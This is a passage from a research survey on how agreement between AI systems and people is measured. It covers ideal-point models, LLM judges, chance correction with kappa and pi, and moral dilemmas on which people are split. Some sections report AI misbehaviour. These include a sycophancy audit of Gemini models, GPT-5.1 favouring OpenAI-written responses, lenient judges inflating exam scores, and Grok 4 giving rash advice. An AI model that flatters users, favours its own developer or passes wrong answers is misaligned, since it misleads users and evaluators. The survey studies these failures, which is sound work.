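They acknowledge that bridges are necessary only for comparisons over time. A researcher who wants to know which governments were close in 2012 doesn't need them. For longer comparisons, a researcher can estimate the model repeatedly, leaving out some of the bridges each time. A result that depends on a handful of resolutions deserves little trust. Even a result that holds up could still be wrong if most of the bridges changed their meaning together, as they might have done when the Cold War ended.

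Consensus decisions are harder to deal with. When every government gives the same answer, the item's location could be anywhere far enough to one side of them all, so the item adds nothing to the estimates. Ideal-point models therefore leave out most of what the Assembly decides. Häge and Hug argue that this can bias the results if resolutions that would have been important for placing states pass without a vote.

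As with agreement rates, the loss matters mainly for claims about how much governments agree overall. Because the unit of the scale is arbitrary, an assembly whose members agree on most issues and one whose members agree on few could produce the same set of ideal points if each voted only on the issues that divided it. Two governments that are two units apart are far apart compared with the others, but they may still agree about most things.

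Mesquita and colleagues tried to include the missing resolutions by looking at who sponsored them. For each of 2,518 drafts from 2009 to 2019, they scored a state 3 if it was an original author, 2 or 1 if it joined later, and 0 if it did not sponsor the draft. The resulting ideal points resemble those from votes, with a broad division between North and South, but more states fall in the middle. Some strong supporters of the US-led order and some of its critics are closer to each other as sponsors than as voters.

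Sponsorship is also ambiguous, because a state that doesn't sponsor a draft may oppose it or just not have got round to sponsoring it. The United States sponsors about as many drafts as a small island state. The new scale also reflects how active a government is at the UN, so it is not a purer measure of the same preferences.

Monroe, Monroe and Hu (2025) argue that the preferences a state reveals also depend on the voting procedure. They find that votes on amendments in committee give more precise estimates for states away from the centre than votes on final resolutions do. Given the information formula, this may be because sponsors write final texts to win large majorities, so those texts rarely divide one outlying government from another, whereas an amendment can.

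Other researchers doubt that preferences are best thought of as positions on a line. Gallop and Minhas (2021), in *A network approach to measuring state preferences*, treat UN votes and alliances as layers of one network and look for the main patterns across both. This lets them use indirect ties, such as two states' relations with the same third state, which comparisons of pairs ignore. A conflict model built on their measure predicted new cases decisively better than models built on ideal points or S. This is a good reason to use the measure for forecasting wars, but it is weaker evidence that the measure captures preferences, because alliances also depend on geography and power, which may help predict conflict whatever governments want.

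### Placing language models on a human scale

To put two groups on one scale, researchers need questions that both have answered. *Bridge Ideal Points* (Bailey, 2021) links members of Congress to Supreme Court justices partly through 42,415 positions that members took on cases before the Court. This step is easy with language models because a researcher can ask a model how it would vote on any item in the record.

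In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) told 43 language models to answer as a member of Congress, a Supreme Court justice or an American voter. They estimated the models' positions together with those of real people in each role.

| People compared | Items | Method | Where the language models fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,327 members of Congress | 1,221 floor votes | Two-dimensional ideal points | Mostly between the parties on the main dimension, liberal on civil rights |
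| 16 Supreme Court justices | 1,749 cases | One-dimensional item response model | All to the left of the moderate conservatives |
| 60,000 voters | 46 survey questions | Principal component analysis, which finds the axis that best summarizes the answers | All on the Democratic side |

In the Court results, the item response model puts every language model to the left of Chief Justice Roberts. Most of the language models still look neutral by raw agreement rate, because they agreed about as often with justices appointed by Republicans as with those appointed by Democrats. Aldahoul and colleagues explain that many cases end in unanimous or nearly unanimous decisions. The item response model gives those cases little weight.

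None of these positions can be taken as a language model's true politics. GLM 5 Turbo is among the most conservative models when compared with Congress, close to the centre of the scale when compared with the Court, and among the most liberal when compared with voters. The role, the questions and the statistical method all differ between comparisons, so these results can't show which of them is responsible for the shift. Aldahoul and colleagues call the positions "role-conditioned" and deny that a language model has a single underlying ideology to estimate.

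The scale for the Court also partly reflects how language models differ from one another, because it includes 40 language models and only 16 justices. In addition, 305 of the 1,749 cases have no recorded votes by individual justices, so the language models' answers alone determine the locations of those cases. A safer procedure is to estimate the items from people's answers alone and then place the language models on the finished scale.

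Aldahoul and colleagues do this in another part of the study, comparing language models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots. They gave three model families the same survey questions at both stages and placed the answers on the voters' scale. All three moved to the left, by as much as 3.4 points on a scale where about seven points separate strong Democrats from strong Republicans. Because the questions and the scale stayed the same, the shift must come from a change in how the models answer. The repeated questions serve the same purpose as bridge resolutions at the UN.

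Another way to give the scale a meaning is to use expert ratings. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) had language models vote for or against real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. Political scientists had already rated the parties' ideologies in surveys. The researchers fitted a regression to predict those ratings from the parties' votes, then applied it to the language models' votes. This works only if votes relate to ideology in the same way for language models as for parties, which may not hold because parties also vote with coalition deals and the next election in mind.

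Refusals need separate treatment because declining to answer is different from giving a moderate opinion. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) uses two item response models in sequence on 105 items. The first estimates how likely a language model is to answer, and the second estimates how strongly it agrees when it does. This avoids the problem in the State Department's figures for Venezuela, which gave the country half a point for every vote it missed.

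For LLM judges, *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) proposes a related model. Each response has a hidden score that represents human preferences. The LLM judge's score is a multiple of the human score plus adjustments for features of the response that make the two differ, and people and the LLM have separate cutoffs between grades. Suppose an LLM judge ranks responses exactly as people do but gives a 4 wherever they would give a 3. Its agreement rate would be poor, but the model would attribute the mismatch to different cutoffs rather than different preferences. If the LLM judge instead preferred longer answers than people do, an adjustment for length could capture that.

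Measuring AI preferences the way Bailey and his co-authors measured those of governments would mean estimating items from people's judgments, checking that each item works the same way for AIs, and using bridge items to follow successive AIs over the years. The studies above try parts of this procedure, mostly on American politics, but nobody seems to have combined them to measure whether AIs share human preferences in general.

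### What could break the comparison?

The method depends on each item having the same location and discrimination for people and AIs. Psychologists call this *measurement invariance*, and *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that comparisons between the two groups aren't valid without it. If the condition fails, the software will still produce a position for the AI, but it won't mean the same thing as a person's position.

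There is strong evidence that this separation often fails. Many questionnaires include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I enjoy parties" and "I avoid parties", and people who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, describes a study in which Meyer and colleagues gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 language models. Scores on the opposite halves of a questionnaire were negatively correlated among people (−0.69 to −0.82) but positively correlated among language models (0.61 to 0.81). General response habits, such as a tendency to agree, accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation between language models' answers, compared with 9 to 16 percent for people. An item response model fitted to people would count much of the effect of these habits as preference when applied to language models.

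Aldahoul and colleagues found that the version of Mistral Nemo without chatbot training supported every policy when "support" was the first option and opposed every policy when "oppose" was first. They rightly excluded it, but less obvious cases can remain in the data. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest language model in their study and the one most affected by reordering the options, ranks among the most liberal in both Congress and the Court, but it may well be answering haphazardly. A standard item response model doesn't separate out respondents who answer haphazardly, so it assigns them ideal points as it does everyone else.

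Wording is a milder problem for the larger language models. When Aldahoul and colleagues reworded the instruction that told models to answer as a voter, kappa between the old and new answers averaged about 0.7. For a model that supports half the policies, this means that about 15 percent of its answers change. The researchers regard the positions as essentially unchanged. That can be true of a model's overall position if the changes go in both directions, but it isn't true of its answers to particular questions. Several models refused to take positions at all when the researchers asked them to answer as an AI.

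Answers can also depend on how questions are presented. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found that splitting one questionnaire across separate requests changed a language model's answers. According to research summarized in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), language models describe themselves in more socially desirable terms as they are asked more questions, by up to 1.2 standard deviations. The same paper reports differences of 5 to 20 percent between translations of the same item.

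To tell such effects from ordinary variation, a researcher has to repeat each question under the same conditions as well as under different ones. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) does this by putting 62 political statements to each language model four times in each of three languages. If a model's answers differ more between languages than between repeats in the same language, the language is affecting them.

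Items can even work differently from one AI to another, so a scale that suits one may be wrong for another. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compares language models that simulate particular people's answers. Given each person's demographic details and memories of the Covid pandemic, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 Plus showed no significant differences in how strongly each item reflected its intended trait, while gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V4-Flash differed on 23 items.

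A single position can also hide a mixture of views. Mistral Large gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing, and other language models had different combinations. Many voters have mixed views too, so this doesn't distinguish AIs from people, but it means that one number describes either poorly. Tests of ability have a similar problem. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that under the two-parameter model, a language model with a higher overall score should do better on every item, but in practice some items suit particular language models. It therefore adds a distance between each language model and each item to the formula.

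*GYROval* notes that Christian Welzel, who created a widely used index of values such as personal freedom and equality, rejects the requirement of strict invariance, and that his index fails to meet it across countries. Only the index's questions on issues such as abortion seem to measure the same thing everywhere. If researchers demanded full invariance, they would also have to give up many comparisons between human populations.

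That is a fair reason not to reject every comparison between people and AIs, but the check is still needed because the response habits that Meyer and colleagues found are several times stronger in language models than in people. The check uses the statistical model to predict how a person with the AI's ideal point would answer each item. If the AI's answers depart from those predictions much more than people's answers do, its ideal point isn't a valid measure of its preferences.

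## How much of the reported agreement between AI judges and people survives correction?

How much agreement survives correction depends on what the AI is judging. A judge of *preference* decides which of two responses is better, while a judge of *correctness* decides whether an answer is right. Both tasks produce an agreement rate, but only the first directly tests whether an AI shares people's preferences.

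In preference tests, researchers usually shuffle the two responses, so people choose the first about half the time. This makes their chance agreement with an AI judge about 50 percent, however often the AI chooses the first. Correction then turns an agreement rate $P$ into $2P - 1$, so 85 percent becomes 0.70 and 70 percent becomes 0.40. The corrected numbers are lower, but they rank judges in the same order and add no information. How researchers treat ties matters more than this correction. In tests of correctness, the base rate depends on how good the answers are, so correction can change which judge looks better.

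### How much depends on ties?

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's choices with people's on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. The table gives the agreement rates for the first parts of these questions. The figures in brackets are corrected for chance agreement, assuming that all possible verdicts are equally likely by chance.

| | Ties included | Ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% (0.49) | 85% (0.70) |
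| Two people | 63% (0.45) | 81% (0.62) |
| Random verdicts | 33% (0) | 50% (0) |

On the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other, with or without ties. On the second part, it did so only when ties were excluded (85 percent against 82). With ties included, it agreed slightly less often (66 percent against 67). It seems fair to conclude that GPT-4 matched people about as well as they matched each other, but not that it did better.

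Excluding ties removed 484 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and people. The published totals imply that the two agreed on only about a third of those 484, by both declaring a tie. Pairs of people agreed on little more than a quarter of the comparisons that the same rule removed for them.

Some of GPT-4's ties were verdicts that changed with the order of the responses, which also counted as ties. In a separate test of this order effect, GPT-4 was consistent only 65 percent of the time. When a person and GPT-4 agree on a tie, the person may therefore have found the responses equally good while GPT-4's choice depended on their order.

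A judge that often changes its verdict in this way also gets an easier test. Zheng and colleagues ran three AI judges on about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots.

| Judge | Agreement with people, ties included | Ties excluded | Comparisons left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 1,944 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 1,567 |
| Claude | 53% | 84% | 1,475 |

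Without ties, the three judges look almost equally good. But Claude's 84 percent covers fewer than half of the votes, because it often failed to give a clear and consistent verdict. With ties included, GPT-4 is at least ten points ahead of the others.

By 2025, AI judges could have the opposite problem of calling too few ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 judged Arena comparisons in a random order and called only 4.25 percent of the single-turn ones ties. It chose the same winner as people 2,298 times and the opposite winner 1,102 times, so its agreement rate without ties was 68 percent. Another method, which scored responses on the key facts they contained, chose the same winner as people 1,862 times and the opposite winner 817 times, for a rate of 70 percent. Excluding ties makes the two methods look nearly the same, although GPT-4.1 contradicted people much more often.

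Some disagreements reflect only weak differences in preference. When people in the MT-Bench study disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its reasoning. People called it reasonable in 75 percent of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34 percent. Some may have noticed a mistake, and others may have given in to a confidently worded explanation.

### Do models agree with each other more than with people?

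GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude agreed with each other on 94 to 96 percent of the Arena votes without ties, about ten percentage points more often than they agreed with people. Wedgwood and colleagues found a similar gap with newer models on 27,734 pairs of responses. They excluded prompts with an objectively correct answer, so their comparison mostly tests preference.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Average agreement with the other two models | How often it chose the second response |
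|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 70.0% | 81.9% | 53.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% | 81.8% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.5% | 82.6% | 52.1% |

After correction for chance, agreement is about 0.4 between a model and a person and about 0.64 between two models. All three models chose the second response more often than the first, while people chose each about equally often. These base rates explain almost none of the gap between 0.4 and 0.64, because they raise the agreement expected by chance between GPT-5.1 and Claude only from 50 to 50.7 percent.

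It is tempting to conclude that the models share tastes that people lack. But the gap could also arise because individual people are less consistent than models. Suppose that a person picks the response most people would prefer 75 percent of the time, that a model does so 90 percent of the time, and that their departures from the majority are independent. The expected agreement rates are then

$$\text{model and person: } 0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.70$$

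$$\text{two models: } 0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$$

These figures are nearly identical to the observed ones, even though the models in this example share no preferences of their own. Two people would agree on only 62.5 percent of pairs, so it would help to know how often people agree with each other on the same pairs.

Wedgwood and colleagues have other evidence that the models share preferences. All three tended to favor responses about concrete structures and measurable processes over ones that embraced flexibility and uncertainty, while people leaned the other way. GPT-5.1 and Claude were also less likely than people to prefer a response that fulfilled a harmful request over one that refused. The models' departures from human preferences are therefore not fully independent of one another, but the agreement rates don't show how much of the gap this explains.

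Some preferences are specific to one model. GPT-5.1 chose responses written by OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. A preference for OpenAI's style is only part of the explanation, because in about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 preferred the OpenAI response and people didn't, the difference between the responses involved refusing a harmful request.

### Marking answers right or wrong

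Suppose a chatbot answers 70 of 100 exam questions correctly. A judge that marks every answer correct, without reading any, agrees with the true grades 70 percent of the time. Its kappa is 0 and its pi is −0.18. Guessing also inflates the agreement rate. A judge that grades 60 of the answers correctly and flips a coin for the other 40 will agree with the true grades on about 80.

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, looked for this problem on a task where people hardly ever disagree. Nine language models answered 400 trivia questions. Eleven language models and two simple text-matching rules then judged the answers using a list of correct ones. Human graders agreed with their group's majority verdict 98.5 percent of the time, with a pi of 0.96.

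Nearly all the judges had high agreement rates with people, but most had a low pi. Llama-3 8B agreed with people well over 80 percent of the time but had a pi of 0.59. The best judge, Llama-3 70B, had a pi of 0.88, 0.08 below that of the human graders.

Part of the difference between 80 percent and 0.59 is a change of scale. If right and wrong answers are equally common, a pi of 0.59 equals an agreement rate of 79.5 percent. But correction also changed how the judges ranked. Gemma 2B, a small language model, agreed with people more often than a rule that accepted only exact matches with the listed answers, yet it had a lower pi.

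Thakur and colleagues also estimated how judges behave when they don't grade properly. In their model, a judge gives the right grade with probability $P_c$. Otherwise it ignores the answer and marks it correct with probability $P_+$. This resembles Gwet's model, in which judges either know or guess, except that the guesses can favor one grade. The next table applies their estimates for three judges to the imaginary exam with 70 correct answers.

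| Judge | $P_c$ | $P_+$ | Agreement with true grades | Exam score it would report | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 80% | 54 | 0.58 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 90% | 80 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 94% | 70 | 0.87 |

Llama-2 70B is no better at grading than JudgeLM 7B, since each properly grades about two thirds of the answers. Llama-2 70B has a much higher agreement rate because it marks nearly everything else correct, and most of the answers are correct. If 30 of 100 answers were wrong, it would pass about 10 of them and report a score ten points too high. GPT-4 Turbo's mistakes cancel out, so its score is accurate.

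Thakur and colleagues report that judges with over 90 percent agreement can give scores more than 10 points away from people's. This is impossible on a single set of right-or-wrong grades, because two scores can't differ by more than the share of answers on which the graders disagree. The agreement rates and the scores may come from different sets of answers. The warning still holds in practice, since a judge with 90 percent agreement can be off by up to 10 points, and Llama-2 70B would be off by almost that much on the imaginary exam.

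Pi does not reliably reveal such errors. A judge that wrongly passes five answers and wrongly fails five gives the exam exactly the right score, and its pi is 0.76. A judge that wrongly passes ten gives a score ten points too high, but its pi is only slightly lower, at 0.73. Anyone who needs an accurate score has to compare the judge's scores directly with people's.

A judge with a low pi can also be good enough for ranking models, since one that marks every model too strictly can still put them in the right order. Mistral 7B had a pi of 0.66, and a rule that only checked whether a listed answer appeared in the response had a pi of 0.64. Both ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with rank correlations of 0.98 and 0.99.

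### When correction changes little

Giving a judge the correct answer can affect measured agreement more than the choice of index does. In Chandak and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V3 graded answers to hard mathematics problems with a pi of 0.72 when it was not given the correct answer and 0.98 when it was. Qwen3 1.7B, a model hundreds of times smaller, reached 0.97 with the correct answer.

The model whose answers the judges graded got about 52 percent of the problems right. With right and wrong answers so evenly split, pi values of 0.72 and 0.98 correspond to agreement rates of about 86 and 99 percent, and a reader would draw the same conclusion from either pair of numbers. But the raw rates would not show whether the judges' errors were mostly passing wrong answers or rejecting right ones. When leading models graded two harder sets of exam questions without being given the correct answers,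 more than 80 percent of their mistakes were passing wrong answers.

Correction also makes little difference in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026), a test of what language models know about Kiswahili and English. Three language models from different companies graded short answers against a list of accepted ones. They were told to allow only differences in capital letters, hyphens and spacing.

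| Language | Agreement between pairs of AI judges | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Kiswahili | 97.5–98.7% | 0.944–0.970 |
| English | 92.8–96.4% | 0.773–0.897 |

The drop is larger in English partly because more of the English answers were correct, which raises the agreement expected by chance. If the lowest agreement rate and lowest kappa in each language belong to the same pair of judges, chance agreement was about 68 percent in English and 55 percent in Kiswahili.

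These rates measure agreement between models on a task that leaves little room for opinion, and even here agreement doesn't guarantee correct grades. While developing the test, Lelièvre and colleagues noticed that many models gave valid synonyms that were missing from the list of accepted answers. Judges that follow the same incomplete list will all reject the same good answer. A native Kiswahili speaker reviewed the questions, and most of their edits added accepted answers.

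The near-perfect agreement in these studies does not show how well AI judges share people's preferences, because preferences have no list of correct answers.

### Judging by written rules

Some tasks fall between correctness and preference, because the judge applies written criteria but people can reasonably disagree about whether a response meets them. *VIAS* (Mittal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of making workplace assistants follow an organization's values, such as confidentiality and innovation. One language model decided whether each response complied with each relevant value, and a second, from a different developer, graded the same responses.

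Both judges were models, so their agreement involves no human judgment. They agreed on 87.6 percent of 41,376 labels, with a kappa of 0.544. Most of the labels were "complies", so the judges would have agreed on about 73 percent by chance.

Their remaining disagreements had a large effect on pass rates because a response passed only if it complied with every relevant value. For three assistants with no special help, the first judge passed 61 to 64 percent of responses and the second only 44 to 47 percent. The comparisons between methods were more stable. All nine of the main comparisons favored the new method under both judges, and the same ones were statistically significant. Two comparisons with other settings were less stable. One lost its significance under the second judge, and the other changed direction but was never significant.

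Mittal and colleagues also had two people label 248 cases.

| Pair | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 76.6% | 0.25 |
| Main AI judge and first person | 80.6% | 0.40 |
| Main AI judge and second person | 81.5% | 0.43 |
| The two AI judges | not given | 0.71 |

The second AI judge had a kappa of only 0.27 with one person and 0.30 with the other. Measured by kappa, the two people agreed only modestly more than chance predicts, and the two AI judges agreed with each other far more than either did with a person. Without this correction, the agreement rates could suggest that the people and the main judge largely shared a standard.

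Mittal and colleagues point out that the main judge agreed with each person at least as well as the people agreed with each other. The kappa between the people was only 0.25, so this is a low standard. More encouragingly, the main judge matched the people's label 90.5 percent of the time when they both gave the same one.

### A judge that missed a third of the cases

Kappa can also look good when a judge misses many of the cases that matter. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) audited Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A Gemini model judged 8,830 responses to prompts that invited flattery, false agreement or help with something unethical. Five people then rated 73 of the responses.

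| | People: sycophantic | People: not sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge: sycophantic | 6 | 0 |
| AI judge: not sycophantic | 3 | 64 |

The agreement rate is 95.9 percent and kappa is 0.78, which Landis and Koch would label "substantial". But the judge missed three of the nine sycophantic responses. A judge that labeled every response "not sycophantic" would have agreed with people 87.7 percent of the time. Calculated separately for each label, as de Vet and colleagues recommend, agreement is 98 percent for "not sycophantic" and 80 percent for "sycophantic".

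Kappa is also very uncertain because there are only nine positive cases. Kappa would have been 0.69 if the judge had missed one more of them, and 0.86 if the judge had caught one more. Keough gives a 95 percent interval of 0.42 to 1.00. The panel also wasn't independent, since it included Keough and three of Keough's relatives. Keough discloses this and treats the ratings as a consistency check rather than as the truth.

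The verdict measures something narrower than sycophancy. The judge scored refusal on a five-point scale, and a response failed if it did what the user asked instead of refusing or redirecting, so a response could pass while flattering the user at length. The judge scored the severity of sycophancy on a separate scale, and those scores had a correlation of only 0.23 with the panel's average. The people on the panel also agreed little with each other about severity, with an average kappa of 0.21, so the weak correlation isn't necessarily due to the judge. Still, the kappa of 0.78 is not evidence that the judge can measure severity.

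Keough's comparison with a second AI judge, DeepSeek V3, shows how easily base rates produce perfect agreement. The two judges agreed on 85 percent of verdicts when the Gemini models had no special instructions, and on all 115 responses they both graded when a short instruction told the models to put truth before agreement with the user. But 99.9 percent of responses with that instruction passed in the full audit, and two judges who passed everything without reading it would also have agreed on all 115.

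### Do clearer instructions bring judges closer to people?

When AI judges disagree, unclear instructions are an obvious possible cause. A developer might rewrite the unclear parts until the judges agree, hoping that this also brings their ratings closer to people's. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether this works on three datasets with existing human ratings. One has news summaries that experts rated for qualities such as coherence, and another has chat responses rated for qualities such as how engaging they are. These ratings are close to judgments of preference. The third has ratings of whether responses to medical questions meet criteria written by physicians, which are closer to judgments of correctness.

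Han and Kim split each set of instructions into separate clauses, 75 in all. Five AI judges from three companies applied every clause to a fifth of the data, which showed where they disagreed most. One of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote the most contested clauses using the judges' disagreements and explanations, without seeing any human ratings. The judges graded the remaining data with the old and new instructions. As a control, they also graded it with instructions in which the same model had rewritten an equal number of other clauses, because rewriting almost any clause and adding examples might raise agreement.

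They wrote down their hypotheses, measures and statistical tests before the evaluation began. They kept this plan in their own version-controlled files rather than an outside registry, and list their changes to it. They measured agreement between the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which extends Scott's pi to more than two judges and, on ordered scales, counts a small difference between ratings as less disagreement than a large one. A rise in alpha counted as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95 percent interval excluded zero.

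The table gives agreement with people as rank correlations for the summaries and chat responses, and as macro F1 for the medical data. Macro F1 averages the separate agreement figures for "met" and "not met". The rows are therefore on different scales, and only figures within a row are comparable.

| | Original instructions | Contested clauses rewritten | Other clauses rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
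| Summaries: judges with each other | 0.577 | 0.646 | 0.572 |
| Summaries: judges with experts | 0.501 | 0.494 | 0.516 |
| Medical: judges with each other | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.359 |
| Medical: judges with physicians | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.665 |
| Chat: judges with each other | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.678 |
| Chat: judges with people | 0.730 | 0.735 | 0.748 |

On the summaries, rewriting the contested clauses raised alpha, the judges' agreement with each other, by 0.069 (interval 0.046 to 0.092). Rewriting other clauses had almost no effect, so the gain depended on choosing the contested ones. The judges' agreement with the experts did not detectably change (−0.007, interval −0.037 to 0.021).

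The other two datasets showed no effect that met the criteria. On the medical data, the rewritten clauses applied to only 15 percent of the items, which would dilute any benefit. Agreement with physicians fell by 0.023, but the fall wasn't significant after Han and Kim corrected for running nine tests. On the chat responses, the judges already agreed well about several of the qualities.

On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after rewriting the contested clauses than after rewriting the others. None of these differences is large enough to rule out chance, and Han and Kim warn that failing to detect a change doesn't prove there was none. The result is still awkward for anyone who uses agreement between AI judges to decide whether instructions have improved. Alpha already corrects for chance, so the judges' extra agreement with each other on the summaries was real,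 but it wasn't agreement with people.

This is probably because an unclear clause has several possible readings, and the AI judges' disagreements don't show which one the human raters had in mind. A model that rewrites the clause using only those disagreements can make it precise but still give it the wrong meaning. The choice of judges may also contribute, because three of the five were Claude models, including the one that rewrote the clauses. On the summaries, the Claude judges had an average kappa of 0.71 with each other under the original instructions, compared with 0.58 for three small models from different companies. The groups also differ in model size, so the gap may not be due to model family alone.

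Judges can make the same mistake even when a clause is clear. One medical criterion is met only if a response does not ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, Han and Kim gave the judges a response that consisted entirely of such questions, and two judges from different companies marked the criterion as met. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, correctly explained that the response should fail, then gave the opposite verdict. This shared error would count as a success in any measure of agreement between the two judges.

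A model's agreement with itself is no more reliable as a guide. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) found that models that applied concepts more consistently also repeated more of the clinical mistakes physicians had identified.

Han and Kim suggest finding the unclear clauses by checking where AI judges disagree, then using a small set of human ratings, or the instructions the human raters received, to decide what each clause should mean.

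## Does agreement hold on questions that divide people?

In the thousand-question test of three AIs, C opposed the majority on 80 percent of the contested items but still had an agreement rate of 91.1 percent. To catch failures like this, some researchers sort items by how strongly people agree and report a separate result for each level.

### Moral dilemmas from Reddit

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters reply with a verdict and their reasons. The researchers collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024. Because language models learn from a great deal of Reddit text, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each post without the forum's jargon, and kept only the 7.2 percent of retellings that the model never recognized in three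 attempts. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 verdicts, or about 32 each. The conference version of the paper (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) adds a check that the retellings kept the original meaning. Readers of the original posts and readers of the retellings agreed on the key facts 86 to 92 percent of the time.

The consensus on a dilemma is the share of commenters who gave the more common verdict, from 50 percent for an even split to 100 percent when everyone agreed. Russo and colleagues divided this range into five bands, with about 324 dilemmas in each. Ten models from six families, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, then judged each dilemma once for every human verdict on it. The gap between a model and people is the difference in how often they called the behaviour acceptable. If people called it acceptable 70 percent of the time and a model did 95 percent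 of the time, the gap is 25 points.

Averaged over all the dilemmas, the gap between models and people was about 25 points for the OpenAI models and larger for the others. Pooling the answers of several models reduced it to 22. Telling a model to answer as a Reddit user of a particular age and gender didn't help. The gap was small where more than 90 percent of people agreed, but where people were split almost evenly it rose to 34 points for the OpenAI models and about 30 for the pool. On these evenly split dilemmas, the models often gave one verdict nearly every time.

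The gap doesn't show that the models side with the minority on divisive questions. The next table gives the gaps for two very simple imaginary AIs, calculated at the midpoint of each band.

| People who give the more common verdict | Gap if the AI always gives that verdict | Gap if the AI calls everything acceptable half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 45 |
| 85% | 15 | 35 |
| 75% | 25 | 25 |
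| 65% | 35 | 15 |
| 55% | 45 | 5 |
| Average | 25 | 25 |

The first AI agrees with the majority on every dilemma, yet its gap grows steadily as consensus falls. We should therefore expect the gap to grow for any AI that answers consistently. The second AI ignores the dilemmas, and its average gap is about the same as the OpenAI models'. The overall figure of 25 points is poor for a model meant to reproduce the spread of human verdicts, but it doesn't show how often the model took the majority's side.

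The models usually gave the verdict "acceptable" on the most divisive dilemmas. It is unclear whether people favoured that verdict too, because the two versions of the paper give opposite base rates. In the first version, 63 percent of comments say the poster was not in the wrong, but in the second, 63 percent say the poster was in the wrong.

### A narrower set of values

Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons behind the verdicts. A language model trained to recognize values extracted 3,783 different expressions from the reasons, which the researchers grouped into 60 values with the help of software and five human reviewers. The ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of the models' mentions but 35.2 percent of people's. Nine of the ten were the same for both. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's, while the models appealed less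 often than people to inclusivity, convenience and communication. Some of this difference is unsurprising, because each human comment usually has a different author.

Their remedy, Dynamic Moral Profiling, puts different values into the model's instructions each time it judges a dilemma. For each topic, the researchers estimated how often people invoke each of the 60 values. They then drew a few at random in proportion to those frequencies and told the model to judge with them in mind. One run might stress honesty and care, and the next autonomy. The method reduced the average gap from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most divisive dilemmas. The share of the ten most common values fell from 81.6 to 51.3 percent. Profiles built from six broad "moral foundations", a well-known scheme in psychology, brought no improvement.

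The five-point gap looks too small. With about 32 answers per dilemma, random variation alone should put even a model with exactly the right probabilities about seven points off on an even split. The answers may not have been independent, or some errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out in the average. The value profiles also came from the same commenters whose verdicts the model had to match, so the method might work less well for another community.

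### Advice from newer models

The ten models in that comparison are now out of date, but newer ones show a similar pattern. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 2,262 everyday problems, each with two possible actions. Ten people chose between the actions for each problem. Each model wrote free-form advice 20 times per problem, with instructions to choose one action, and another model recorded which action each response recommended.

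Where people were evenly divided, a typical model recommended the same action more than 90 percent of the time. Answers from ten model families agreed at least 83 percent of the time, so switching to another company's model would rarely have changed the advice. The models' advice varied less than people's, but people were so divided that neither action was clearly wrong to recommend.

The results are more worrying where at least eight of the ten people agreed. Even some leading models recommended the opposite action in 15 to 20 percent of those cases. In one problem, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people said to wait, but Grok 4 told the user to book.

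*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compares a panel of nine models with 100 people on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. On a scale from 0 for identical answers to 1 for no overlap, the distance between the panel and people was 0.19 for the third of the questions on which people agreed most and 0.35 for the third on which they agreed least. Part of the increase comes from having only nine votes. If people divided equally among the three possible answers, nine random votes with the same probabilities would be an average distance of 0.18 from the human answers.

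### What should an AI match when people disagree?

Suppose 60 percent of people call an action acceptable, and an AI always gives the majority's answer. This suits decisions that have to be the same for everyone, such as whether a forum removes a certain type of post. It also gives the highest possible agreement rate with individual people.

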